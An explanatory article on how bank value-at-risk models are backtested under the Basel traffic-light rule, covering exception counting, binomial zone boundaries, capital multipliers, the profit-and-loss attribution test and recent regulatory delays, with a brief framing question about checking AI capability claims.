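# Backtesting bank value-at-risk models, the traffic-light rule, and AI capability claims

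## What value-at-risk measures and why regulators check it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed over a short period only a small, stated share of the time. Large banks calculate it every day for their trading positions. Since the late 1990s, many have also used it, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate how much capital they must hold against those positions. Supervisors backtest the daily estimates by comparing them with actual results, and a bank whose losses exceed its estimates too often must hold more capital.

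The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975. The Committee, made up of bank supervisors and central banks, agrees on standards, and national authorities put them into force.

### The trading book and the capital behind it

A bank usually makes a loan to collect the interest and get its money back. Its trading book holds bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives that it means to sell again soon or hopes to profit from as their prices change. The definition in the Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) also includes positions that come from making markets for customers and positions that hedge the rest of the book. Banks revalue all of these at market prices every day, so when prices fall they record the loss the same day. Loans produce no such daily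 figure, which leaves little to test a daily forecast against.

A bank's capital is mostly what shareholders have paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Accord of 1988 dealt mainly with credit risk. It required internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by the risk that borrowers would not repay. In 1996 the Basel Committee amended the accord to add "an explicit capital cushion for the price risks" of trading (*Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks*, 1996). Banks tend to regard capital as expensive funding and prefer to hold less of it than their supervisors would like.

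### VaR in words and as a quantile

Major financial firms began using VaR in the late 1980s, and J.P. Morgan encouraged its use in 1994 by publishing its RiskMetrics system. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, define VaR using a chosen probability of *x* percent and a holding period of *t* days, both of which must be stated for a VaR figure to have meaning. VaR is the loss that the portfolio should have only an *x* percent chance of exceeding over the next *t* days, assuming its positions don't change.

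Let *F* be the distribution function of the portfolio's result over the next day, given what the bank knows tonight. For any amount, *F* gives the probability that the result will be that amount or worse. VaR at probability *q* is the inverse, *F*⁻¹(*q*), which statisticians call the *q*-quantile. With *q* at 1%, it is the result that divides the worst 1% of possible days from the other 99%. Banks usually drop the minus sign and report VaR as a positive loss. The model's coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within VaR. A 1% VaR should therefore have 99% coverage, and practitioners call it a 99% VaR.

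Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $21.5 million. In such a distribution, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Multiplying 2.33 by $21.5 million gives a one-day 99% VaR of about $50 million. The bank should make money or lose less than that amount on 99 days in a hundred.

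The figure is realistic for the period. *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997) lists average value-at-risk for 1996, taken from banks' annual reports. Bankers Trust reported $39 million at the 99% level, and J.P. Morgan reported $21 million at the 95% level. Part of the gap comes from the choice of percentile. Assuming a normal distribution, J.P. Morgan's figure would be about $30 million at 99%.

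VaR does not measure how large the loss will be on the one day in a hundred when losses exceed it. Losses of $51 million and $500 million both exceed a VaR of $50 million. Another measure, expected shortfall, is meant to fill this gap by averaging the losses on the worst days.

### Estimating it from past prices

Nobody knows the true distribution *F*, so the bank has to estimate it. Many banks use historical simulation. The bank calculates what tonight's positions would gain or lose if the market moves of a past day happened again tomorrow. It repeats this for every day in a historical period, ranks the results from worst to best, and reads the VaR from that ranking. With 500 past days, the 99% VaR is about the fifth-worst result.

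Historical simulation doesn't assume that returns follow a bell curve, but it does assume that tomorrow will resemble some day in the chosen window. A long window reacts slowly when markets turn rough, while a short one may contain only calm days. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) of the Federal Reserve Board studied five large US banks and found that three used standard historical simulation and a fourth used a version that gave more influence to recent volatility. The banks' windows ran from one to five years and averaged about three.

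These choices can change the VaR figure considerably. Simons (1996), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calculated the one-day 99% VaR of a single US Treasury bond futures contract on 24 May 1996, when the contract was worth $110,000. Using a year of daily returns and assuming a normal distribution, she got $1,551. The same method with only the last two months of returns gave $1,669. She then took the first percentile of the year's actual returns, without assuming a normal distribution, and got $1,903, almost 23% more than the first figure. The actual returns had "fat tails", meaning more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce. All three figures are defensible for this one contract, and a real trading book can depend on several thousand market prices and rates.

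### Why regulators let banks use their own models

In April 1993 the Basel Committee first proposed a fixed formula for every bank. Its *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) records the industry's objections. The formula gave too little credit for diversification, although losses in one market often come with gains in another. It did not fit the systems banks already ran, so they would have had to calculate their risk twice. It also ignored the most accurate techniques, so it gave banks no reason to improve how they measured risk.

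In the second half of 1994 the Committee tested the alternative. It gave fifteen large banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for its ten-day 99% VaR on the same date. The raw answers were far apart. After the Committee allowed for mistakes in entering the portfolio and differences in how banks treated options, slightly more than half of the answers were reasonably close together, but significant dispersion remained. Some banks used a few months of price history and others several years, and they added up risks across markets in different ways. The Committee was reassured enough to go ahead, though the results could be read at least as easily as a reason for caution.

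The amendment of January 1996, due to take effect by the end of 1997, let banks either use the regulator's fixed formula (the standardised approach) or seek approval to use their own model (the internal models approach). US regulators went further and required any institution with significant market risk to use its own VaR model, under a final rule published in the Federal Register (1996). Hendricks and Hirtle counted seventeen commercial banks above the US size threshold at the end of 1996, which together held nearly 98% of the trading positions of all US commercial banks.

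Under the internal models approach, a bank's own value-at-risk estimate set its capital requirement, which gave the bank an incentive to keep the estimate low. It could do this without cheating, by choosing whichever of several defensible methods gave the smallest estimate. In 1995 the Basel Committee wrote that the use of models for capital must not create "a bias in favour of less rigorous assumptions".

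The Committee responded partly by limiting banks' choices. Every bank had to compute VaR daily, at the 99% confidence level, for a ten-day price move, from at least one year of data. Banks could still choose the type of model, but they needed a risk unit independent of their traders and had to use the model in everyday management as well as for the regulator. Hendricks and Hirtle thought this last condition would help, since managers who rely on a risk figure have their own reasons to want it accurate. That is plausible, but managers can also keep one figure for themselves and another for the regulator, and in 1995 the Committee had expressly said that the parameters need not be the same. The stakes looked moderate at first. Hendricks and Hirtle roughly estimated that the new charge for general market movements would raise required capital by between 1.5% and 7.5% at the US banking companies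 they examined.

### The 1996 capital formula

The formula is in section B.4 of the amendment. Each day the bank must hold capital equal to the larger of two amounts:

- the previous day's ten-day VaR;
- the average of the ten-day VaR figures for the preceding sixty business days, times a multiplier of at least 3.

The amount based on the recent average nearly always sets the requirement, because yesterday's figure would have to be more than three times that average to exceed it. Using an average also keeps the requirement from changing sharply with each day's trading.

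Few banks estimated ten-day losses directly. The Basel Committee allowed them to multiply a one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The reasoning is that if daily results are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times the standard deviation. Real markets do not quite behave like this, since turbulent days tend to come together. The shortcut also suits options badly because their values do not move in proportion to the underlying price.

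For the portfolio with a one-day VaR of $50 million, the ten-day VaR is about $158 million. If it stays there for sixty days, the bank must hold three times that amount in capital, or about $474 million. Supervisors can set the multiplier above 3 if they think poorly of the bank's risk management, and a poor backtest adds as much as 1 more. With a multiplier of 4, the bank would need about $632 million. If the model leaves out risks specific to the issuer of a single bond or share, those risks carry a separate charge.

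The multiplier was the most disputed part of the scheme. Some banks told the Basel Committee that their models were precise enough not to need it. The Committee replied that price changes have fatter tails than many models assume, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that a figure based on end-of-day positions misses the risks traders take during the day. Hendricks and Hirtle added that even with a perfect model, a bank that held only its ten-day 99% VaR as capital should expect trading losses to use up all of it roughly every four years, because four years contain about a hundred ten-day periods. Several banks might be hit at once.

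Hendricks and Hirtle considered asking banks for a far stricter figure, such as a loss that they should exceed only once in 100,000 periods. They objected that events so rare leave almost no observations, so nobody could check whether a model had the probability right, and the requirement would bring only "a false sense of precision". Supervisors therefore chose a percentile that can be tested on ordinary trading days and used a blunt multiplier to cover rarer losses. Hendricks and Hirtle worked for a supervisor and were defending its rule, but their argument seems right. It justifies using some multiplier, but not 3 in particular, which the Committee chose by judgement after considering stress tests and banks' past trading results.

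### The idea of a backtest

Fixed parameters and independent risk units limit how far a bank can understate its risk, but they do not show whether it has done so. To check, the supervisor has to compare the bank's forecasts with its actual results. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) adopted a practice that many banks already used. Each evening the bank records its VaR for the next day. If the next day's loss is larger than that forecast, the day counts as an exception.

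If a bank's model is accurate, losses should exceed its 99% value-at-risk forecast on 1% of days. That is an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Chance alone will produce none in some years and four or five in others, so the supervisor has to decide how many are too many and how much extra capital to require for each additional one. It must also decide what counts as the day's result, because the books include fees and trades made after the forecast. Whatever it decides, a bank that habitually understates its risk will eventually have too many exceptions, and the supervisor can count them without seeing how the model works.

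The test checks the one-day VaR, but the capital requirement is based on the ten-day figure. A year has only about 26 separate ten-day periods, and an accurate 99% model would produce about a quarter of an exception over that many periods, far too few to tell a good model from a bad one. Traders also change their positions a great deal in ten days. Counting one-day exceptions works only because there are about 250 trading days a year, and it leaves both the square-root-of-ten step and the multiplier of 3 untested.

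A bank's forecast can be checked against the outcome the next day. Claims about what an AI system can do often have no outcome to check against, especially claims that it cannot do something dangerous. The question is how much of the method used to check banks would still work for such claims.

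## Which profit or loss counts as the outcome

A bank can calculate its profit or loss for a day in several ways. Suppose a bank owns $2 billion of government bonds when it calculates its VaR on Monday evening. Bond prices fall throughout Tuesday, and the bank's traders sell half of the bonds at noon. The sales desk also earns commissions from customers who are selling. Tuesday's accounts include the effects of the noon sale and the commissions, but the VaR forecast was for a portfolio that stayed the same until Tuesday evening and earned no commissions. Supervisors have to decide which profit or loss to compare with the forecast.

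### The 1996 argument over "contaminated" results

Banks and supervisors were already arguing about which profit or loss to use when the first backtesting rules came out. Many people objected to comparing VaR with actual results, because VaR assumes that positions do not change, while actual results are "contaminated" by fees and by trades made after the forecast. The Basel Committee found this persuasive for ten-day results, because portfolios change so much in that time. This was one reason it chose to test one-day VaR against one-day results, which reduces the contamination but does not remove it.

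Trading during the day tends to make results more volatile, so it can push a loss past VaR even when the model measured the previous evening's positions correctly. Fee income tends to arrive steadily, and it can hide a faulty model. Suppose the bank with the earlier portfolio, whose one-day 99% VaR is $50 million, also earns $8 million in fees every day. If its model wrongly gave a VaR of $42 million, the accounts would show a loss above $42 million only when the positions lost more than $50 million, which happens on 1% of days. The bank would record about as many exceptions as expected, although its forecast was 16% too low.

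Others disagreed, arguing that a bank's actual results matter most and that banks should test VaR against them whatever the model assumes. They thought a bank could roughly correct for fees by subtracting the average daily result from each day's figure before running the test. The Committee also described a more refined method, in which the bank would split each day's income into fees, spreads, market movements and intraday trading.

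The Committee found a use for both kinds of result. To check whether a bank has calculated VaR properly, VaR should be compared with the profit or loss that the evening's positions would have made if left unchanged. Actual results can show that even a correctly calculated VaR fails to capture how much the bank's trading income varies. If its traders often lose money between one evening and the next, for example, the bank is running a risk that its VaR leaves out. In 1996, however, the Committee only urged banks to develop the ability to run both tests, and it let national supervisors decide which to emphasise. Two banks in different countries could therefore have had different numbers of exceptions despite having the same trading record.

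### Actual and hypothetical results today

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has since made its advice a requirement. Under its *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the current international standard, a bank must compare its one-day VaR with two profit-or-loss results for every day.

The hypothetical profit and loss is the change in value of the previous evening's positions at today's market prices. It ignores intraday trades and new or altered deals, which the actual profit and loss includes. Both exclude fees and commissions, so neither matches the figure in the bank's accounts.

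Banks adjust the value of some positions for such things as the chance that a customer will fail to pay. They leave any adjustment that has a separate capital charge out of both the actual and the hypothetical result. All other adjustments linked to market risk go into the actual result, but normally only those that the bank updates daily go into the hypothetical one. The bank is not allowed to smooth the rest over time, so an adjustment that it recalculates once a month affects the actual result on a single day and could cause an exception even when markets were quiet.

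A bank must also calculate both results with the same pricing models and market data that it uses for its reported daily profit, so it cannot use more favorable valuations for the backtest. For a position that rarely trades, the outcome therefore comes from the bank's pricing model, not from a sale.

The bank counts exceptions separately for each result and takes the larger total. The table shows an invented, very bad week for a bank whose VaR is $50 million every evening. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and for simplicity the two results differ only by the profit or loss on intraday trades.

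| Day | Hypothetical result | Intraday trades | Actual result | Fees | Result including fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −56 (exception) | +10 | −46 | +4 | −42 |
| Tuesday | −30 | −25 | −55 (exception) | +8 | −47 |
| Wednesday | +12 | +3 | +15 | +5 | +20 |
| Thursday | −53 (exception) | −1 | −54 (exception) | +6 | −48 |
| Friday | −58 (exception) | +15 | −43 | +4 | −39 |
| Exceptions | 3 | | 2 | | 0 |

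The bank counts three exceptions for the week. On Monday and Friday, its traders sold early enough to keep the actual loss below VaR, so a test based only on actual results would have missed those two exceptions. On Tuesday, the traders' own trades caused the exception. If fees had been included, there would have been no exceptions that week.

Taking the larger count stops a bank from choosing whichever definition gives it fewer exceptions. It also makes the test slightly harsher for an accurate model, since the larger of two counts is on average higher than either count alone. But it is more lenient than counting every day on which either loss exceeded VaR, which would give four for this week. A bank with four exceptions of each kind, on eight different days, would have a count of four rather than eight.

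### Missing figures and exceptions that a bank may disregard

If a bank cannot produce a day's profit and loss, or its VaR, that day counts as an exception. Otherwise a bank could improve its record by failing to produce figures for its worst days, which are also when its systems are most likely to have problems. Because the count also reflects record-keeping, five days with missing figures in a year would take a bank out of the green zone, which ends at four exceptions, even if it never lost money.

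Conversely, a bank may sometimes disregard an exception that really happened. The value of a trading book depends on risk factors, market prices and rates such as the yield on a five-year bond. Some of them trade so seldom that the bank has too few prices to model them. The Bank of England's *CP9/26* (2026) describes UK rules that require either at least 24 verifiable prices over twelve months, with at least four in any 90-day period, or at least 100 in total. A risk factor without enough prices is "non-modellable", and the bank holds a separate amount of capital for it.

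A bank may disregard an exception if it can show that a non-modellable risk factor caused it and that the separate capital for that factor is larger than the day's loss. The bank must notify its supervisor, who can object, and must keep a history of the factor's movements and evidence that it caused the loss.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires the separate capital for a non-modellable factor to exceed the whole loss, not only the part above VaR, before an exception can be disregarded. In its example, a trading desk (a group of traders whose results the bank tracks together) loses EUR 1.5 million on a day when its VaR is EUR 1 million. The desk's separate capital for the factor is EUR 0.8 million, which would cover the EUR 0.5 million above VaR, but the exception still counts because the capital is less than the whole loss. This strict reading seems right where the factor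 caused the whole loss, since EUR 0.8 million was then too little capital for it, but it is arguably too harsh where the factor caused only part of the loss.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A backtest can show that a bank's VaR was too low without showing why. One possible reason is that the risk model values the positions incorrectly. Banks often calculate reported profit with one set of systems and measure risk with another, and the risk model may use fewer risk factors and simpler pricing formulas. For example, it might use one yield for many different companies' bonds. If the model leaves out something that moves a desk's profits, its VaR estimate will leave it out too.

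The attribution test looks for such gaps one desk at a time. The Basel Committee developed it as part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, its rewriting of the market-risk rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The test has four steps:

1. Each day the bank calculates the desk's hypothetical profit and loss, exactly as it does for the backtest.
2. It calculates the desk's "risk-theoretical" profit and loss for the same day. This is the change in value that the risk model produces from the day's real market movements, using only the risk factors in that model.
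3. Over the latest 250 trading days, it ranks each series from the lowest result to the highest and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. This is the Spearman correlation, *r* = cov(*R*ₕ, *R*ₜ) / (σₕ σₜ), where *R*ₕ and *R*ₜ are the hypothetical and theoretical ranks and σₕ and σₜ are their standard deviations. It equals 1 if both series put the days in the same order, and it is near 0 if the orders are unrelated.
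4. It calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any amount of money, the bank finds the share of days on which each series was at or below that amount. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any amount.

Each day is 1/250 of the sample, so a KS statistic of 0.12 means the largest gap between the two shares is 30 days.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence for the desk |
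|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | It may use the internal model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | It may use the internal model but pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | It must use the standardised approach |

A desk in the amber or red zone can return to normal treatment only once its attribution results are green again and it has met the backtesting limits over the previous twelve months.

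The two statistics detect different faults. Suppose a desk's results follow a normal distribution and the risk model reports every gain and loss at half its true size. The ranks match perfectly, so the correlation is 1, but the KS statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. If the model instead produces the right set of amounts but assigns them to the wrong days, the KS statistic is zero, but the correlation is close to zero, so the desk is again in the red zone.

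Smaller errors can pass. If the model shrinks every result by a fifth, the correlation is still 1 and the KS statistic should be only about 0.05, which is green. But VaR would also be a fifth too low, and with normally distributed results the losses would exceed it on about 3% of days. The desk should then expect about eight exceptions a year, where an accurate model would have two or three. The Committee calls the two tests complementary, and here a backtest has a fair chance of detecting an error that the other test passes.

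The Committee also gives p-values of 0.264 for the KS threshold of 0.09 and 0.055 for the threshold of 0.12. These are the chances that two independent samples from the same distribution would differ by at least that much. The two profit series cover the same positions on the same days, so they are far from independent, and the p-values are not the chance of failing a good model.

Banks may remove some harmless differences before running the test. If a desk in Tokyo closes its books hours before the risk department in London collects its prices, the bank may recalculate the theoretical result using prices from the desk's closing time. It must document and justify such changes. It may not adjust the hypothetical result to match the risk model's data, because the model's inputs would then affect the outcome used to test it.

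The attribution test also affects the bank-wide backtest, because each quarter the bank uses its desks' latest test results to update the portfolio that the backtest covers. A desk that fails moves to the standardised approach, so the bank-wide count mostly reflects the desks whose models have passed. If the passing desks account for less than 10% of the bank's market-risk capital, the bank can no longer use internal models at all.

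### Regulators postpone the attribution test

Several regulators now doubt that the test works well enough to decide a desk's capital. Banks told the Bank of England that the test cannot always separate good models from bad ones, and they particularly criticized the Spearman correlation. On a well-hedged desk, for example, gains and losses nearly cancel, so daily results are close to zero and small differences in data can scramble their ranks even when the risk model is sound. A desk that takes large, simple bets would easily achieve a high correlation.

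The Bank still considers the test an important safeguard. UK banks will start using the new internal models rules on 1 January 2028. The Bank has proposed that for the first three years, instead of the one year already planned, a failed test should not automatically move a desk to the standardised approach. Banks would keep reporting their results, which the Bank would use to judge whether suitable thresholds exist, and supervisors could still act on serious concerns about a model.

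The European Union plans a similar pause. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) would let desks that fail the test keep using internal models until the end of 2029. The Commission notes that desks may fail for reasons unrelated to faults in the model, and it wants to avoid putting EU banks at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. The European Parliament and the Council were still examining the act in August 2026, according to Diritto Bancario's *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026).

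For three years, the act would require banks to "consider" that the theoretical and hypothetical results of these desks are close, so EU law would assume what the test is supposed to measure. The act would also let banks treat a risk factor as modellable with as few as two verifiable prices, which should leave them fewer exceptions to disregard.

Market-risk rules that US regulators proposed in March 2026 would require both backtesting and attribution testing for each desk, but attribution results would have no regulatory consequences for three years, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a congressional committee she expected regulators to finish the rules before the end of the year.

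## How exceptions are counted and turned into capital

Every quarter, a bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. In the United States, under *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, five or more exceptions meant a higher multiplier. Because the window moves forward a quarter at a time, each exception stays in about four successive counts, so one bad week can affect a bank's capital for a year.

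The number five, and the rest of the scale, come from a short calculation about luck.

### The binomial distribution behind the zones

Suppose a bank's model is accurate, so that each day has a 1% chance of producing an exception, and suppose that what happens on one day has no effect on the next. The number of exceptions then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

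*P*(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. With no exceptions the formula reduces to 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. A single exception can fall on any of 250 days, and its probability is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. Two exceptions can fall on any of 31,125 pairs of days, which makes two the most likely count, at 25.7%. After that the chances drop quickly, to 13.4% for four, 6.7% for five and 1.0% for seven.

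The calculation is appealing largely because it requires no assumption about the size or distribution of the bank's gains and losses. But it assumes that trading days are independent, and they often are not.

The Basel Committee set the boundaries by adding up these chances. Yellow (now called amber) begins at the smallest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. That number is five, for which the chance is 95.88%, compared with 89.22% for four. Red begins at ten, where the cumulative chance reaches 99.99%. For a sample of a different length, supervisors are supposed to redo this calculation.

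An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year. This is higher than the 5% that the 95.88% figure might suggest, because that figure includes years with exactly five exceptions, which are already yellow. If the Committee had started the yellow zone at six, only 4.1% of accurate models would have left the green zone. An accurate model is much less likely to reach the red zone. By the same formula, it has ten or more exceptions in about one year out of 4,000.

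A bank with a perfect model has a 10.8% chance of a yellow result in any one year and a better than 40% chance of at least one over five separate years. A supervisor with twenty such banks should expect about two yellow results a year.

### Accurate models that fail and inaccurate models that pass

Rejecting an accurate model is a type 1 error, and accepting an inaccurate one is a type 2 error. To find the probability of type 2 errors, the Committee repeated the calculation for models whose true coverage was below 99%. The table below rearranges the Committee's probabilities to give the chance of each zone.

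| True coverage of the model | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage produces twice as many exceptions as it should, on average, but still stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. At 97% coverage, a model produces three times as many and stays green in 12.8% of years.

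These models understate VaR substantially, even though their coverage is only one or two percentage points below the 99% standard. If results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the average and the 97th lies 1.88, so the correct VaR is nearly 25% larger than the 97% model's. A bank that should report a VaR of $50 million would report about $40 million with a 97% model, or about $44 million with a 98% model.

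No single cut-off keeps both errors low. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of the 98% models. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce false rejections to 1.4%, but 37.5% of the 97% models and 76.4% of the 98% models would then pass. Lowering it to three would let through only 12.2% of the 98% models but reject 45.7% of accurate ones.

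This is why the Committee rejected a single cut-off. It set one boundary where a problem with the model is worth investigating and another where a problem is almost certain. The response is graded in the yellow zone between them, where it is up to the bank to show that its model is sound and supervisors have some freedom to waive the capital add-on.

The caution about yellow results seems justified, and the case for it is stronger than the error rates alone suggest, because the chance that a model with five or more exceptions is bad also depends on how common bad models are. Suppose that out of 1,000 banks, 900 have accurate models and 100 have models with 98% coverage. About 97 of the first group and 56 of the second would have five or more exceptions, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged banks would have accurate models. If half of all models were bad, most of the flagged banks would have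 bad models. A supervisor cannot tell from the Committee's probabilities how common bad models are.

### The add-ons

In the 1996 rules, the multiplier starts at 3 and the backtest can add as much as 1.00 to it. In the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which accompanies the current standard, the multiplier starts at 1.50 and can rise to 2.00.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance of this many or fewer with an accurate model | 1996 add-on | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier |
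|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 8.11% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 1 | 28.58% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 54.32% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 3 | 75.81% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 4 | 89.22% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (amber) | 5 | 95.88% | 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow (amber) | 6 | 98.63% | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow (amber) | 7 | 99.60% | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow (amber) | 8 | 99.89% | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
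| Yellow (amber) | 9 | 99.97% | 0.85 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 99.99% (for ten) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Committee wanted each add-on to be large enough to bring a deficient model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days are 2% of days, which implies 98% coverage. In a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times as far from the average as the 98th (2.33 standard deviations against 2.05), so the bank's VaR must be multiplied by 1.14 to meet the standard. Applying that factor to the base multiplier of 3 gives about 3.4, so the add-on is 0.40.

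The same method reproduces nearly the whole scale. For six to ten exceptions, it gives add-ons of 0.53, 0.65, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99, compared with the Committee's 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 1.00. The Committee wrote that fat tails had been an important factor in choosing the increments, but its figures are almost the same as those the method gives without fat tails. If results followed Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for fat-tailed returns, the 99th percentile would be about 1.22 times the 98th, and five exceptions would call for an add-on of about 0.66.

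An accurate model that produces five exceptions by chance gets the same 13% increase as a model whose true coverage is only 98%, unless the supervisor accepts that the cause was bad luck.

### What the exceptions cost

The bank with a steady one-day VaR of $50 million needs about $474 million of capital if it has four or fewer exceptions. If its supervisor applies the add-ons in the table, seven exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.65 and the requirement to about $577 million, and ten exceptions raise the multiplier to 4 and the requirement to about $632 million.

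The fifth exception adds about $63 million to the capital requirement, the largest step on the scale. Each one from the sixth to the tenth adds between $16 million and $24 million, and the eleventh adds nothing.

The $577 million is close to what the bank would have needed with a correct model. Seven exceptions imply coverage of 97.2%, so under a normal distribution the VaR should have been about $61 million instead of $50 million. Three times the ten-day equivalent of $61 million is about $577 million. If the model really is that far off, the add-on removes the benefit of understating risk from then on, but it does not make up for the bank's capital shortfall while the exceptions accumulated.

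Because exception counts vary by luck, the multiplier is best compared across models as an average. Weighting each multiplier by the Committee's probabilities gives an average of 3.05 for an accurate model, 3.32 for a model with 98% coverage and 3.63 for one with 97% coverage. A bank whose true VaR is $50 million would hold about $482 million on average with an accurate model. If it used a 97% model and reported $40 million, it would hold only about $384 million under a fixed multiplier of 3, but about $465 million on average with the add-ons. The add-ons therefore recover most of the shortfall on average, even though the backtest cannot reliably tell which banks have a bad model. These figures assume normally distributed results, independent days and supervisors who apply every add-on, and they don't measure whether the add-ons deter banks from understating risk.

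The scale ends at 4, which is too low for models that are much worse. A model with 90% coverage would need a multiplier of about 5.4 to meet the 99% standard. The real sanction for such a bank is that its supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model.

The starting value of 3 was a matter of judgement, but Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, reports a later argument by Gerhard Stahl for nearly the same number. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average, whatever its distribution. For a symmetric distribution, the chance of a loss more than *k* standard deviations below the average is at most 1/(2*k*²). Setting that limit to 1% gives a *k* of about 7.07, which is 3.03 times the 2.33 standard deviations of a normal 99% VaR. A multiplier of 3 therefore roughly covers a bank that has the right standard deviation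 but a completely wrong distribution shape.

The add-ons cover the possibility that a bank also has the standard deviation wrong. Stahl's argument is a good defence of 3, but it doesn't show that 3 is the only reasonable choice. Some banks scaled a ten-day VaR up to a year for their internal capital planning, and GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* notes that the square-root-of-time rule then gives a factor of five.

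### The current multipliers apply to a different risk figure

The current multipliers are half the 1996 ones, apart from a small difference at six exceptions, so an exception raises required capital by nearly the same percentage as before. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now applies them to expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, rather than to VaR. For a normal distribution this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as a 99% VaR. But banks must calibrate it to the worst twelve months for their portfolio in a history going back at least to 2007, and they must assume that some positions would take up to 120 days to sell instead of ten. Both requirements tend to raise the figure, which probably explains why a lower multiplier seemed enough.

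Supervisors still count exceptions against a one-day 99% VaR. The current guidance repeats the 1996 reasoning about returning a model to the 99th percentile, although the multiplier now applies to expected shortfall. A bank's daily VaR could be too low because its model reacts slowly to new market conditions, while its expected shortfall, which is calibrated to a past crisis, is adequate. The reverse is also possible. The two figures usually share much of the same model, so too many exceptions are still some reason to distrust the capital figure, but a weaker reason than in 1996.

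Not every country has switched. UK banks will not switch until 2028, and the European Commission noted that the US proposal of March 2026 gave no starting date. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission's act of 4 June also introduces temporary multipliers for market-risk capital. These multipliers do not depend on how accurate a bank's forecasts are.

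### Kupiec's test and the limits of one year of data

The zones are a supervisor's version of an ordinary statistical test. Paul Kupiec published the best-known form of it while the Basel rules were still under discussion. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed what later writers call the proportion-of-failures test. It compares how well two explanations fit the observed count: that exceptions have a 1% chance each day, and that their chance is whatever share of days the bank actually experienced. With *N* exceptions in *T* days, *p* = 0.01 and *p̂* = *N*/*T*, the statistic is

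POF = 2 ln [ ((1 − *p̂*)/(1 − *p*))^(*T* − *N*) × (*p̂*/*p*)^*N* ]

If exactly 1% of days are exceptions, the two explanations are identical, so the statistic is zero. It grows as the observed share moves away from 1% in either direction. With an accurate model and a long enough sample, it should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a tester who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms rejects the model when the statistic is above 3.84.

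For ten exceptions in 250 days, *p̂* is 0.04. The 240 days without an exception contribute 240 × ln(0.96/0.99), or −7.39, and the ten exceptions contribute 10 × ln 4, or 13.86. Doubling their sum, 6.48, gives a statistic of about 13, far above 3.84. Seven exceptions give 5.50, which is also a rejection, but six give 3.56 and five give 1.96. The Basel scale therefore starts raising a bank's capital requirement at five exceptions, too few to reject the model at the conventional 5% level. Acting on such weak evidence is defensible for a modest add-on that the bank can contest, but much less so for withdrawing approval of its model.

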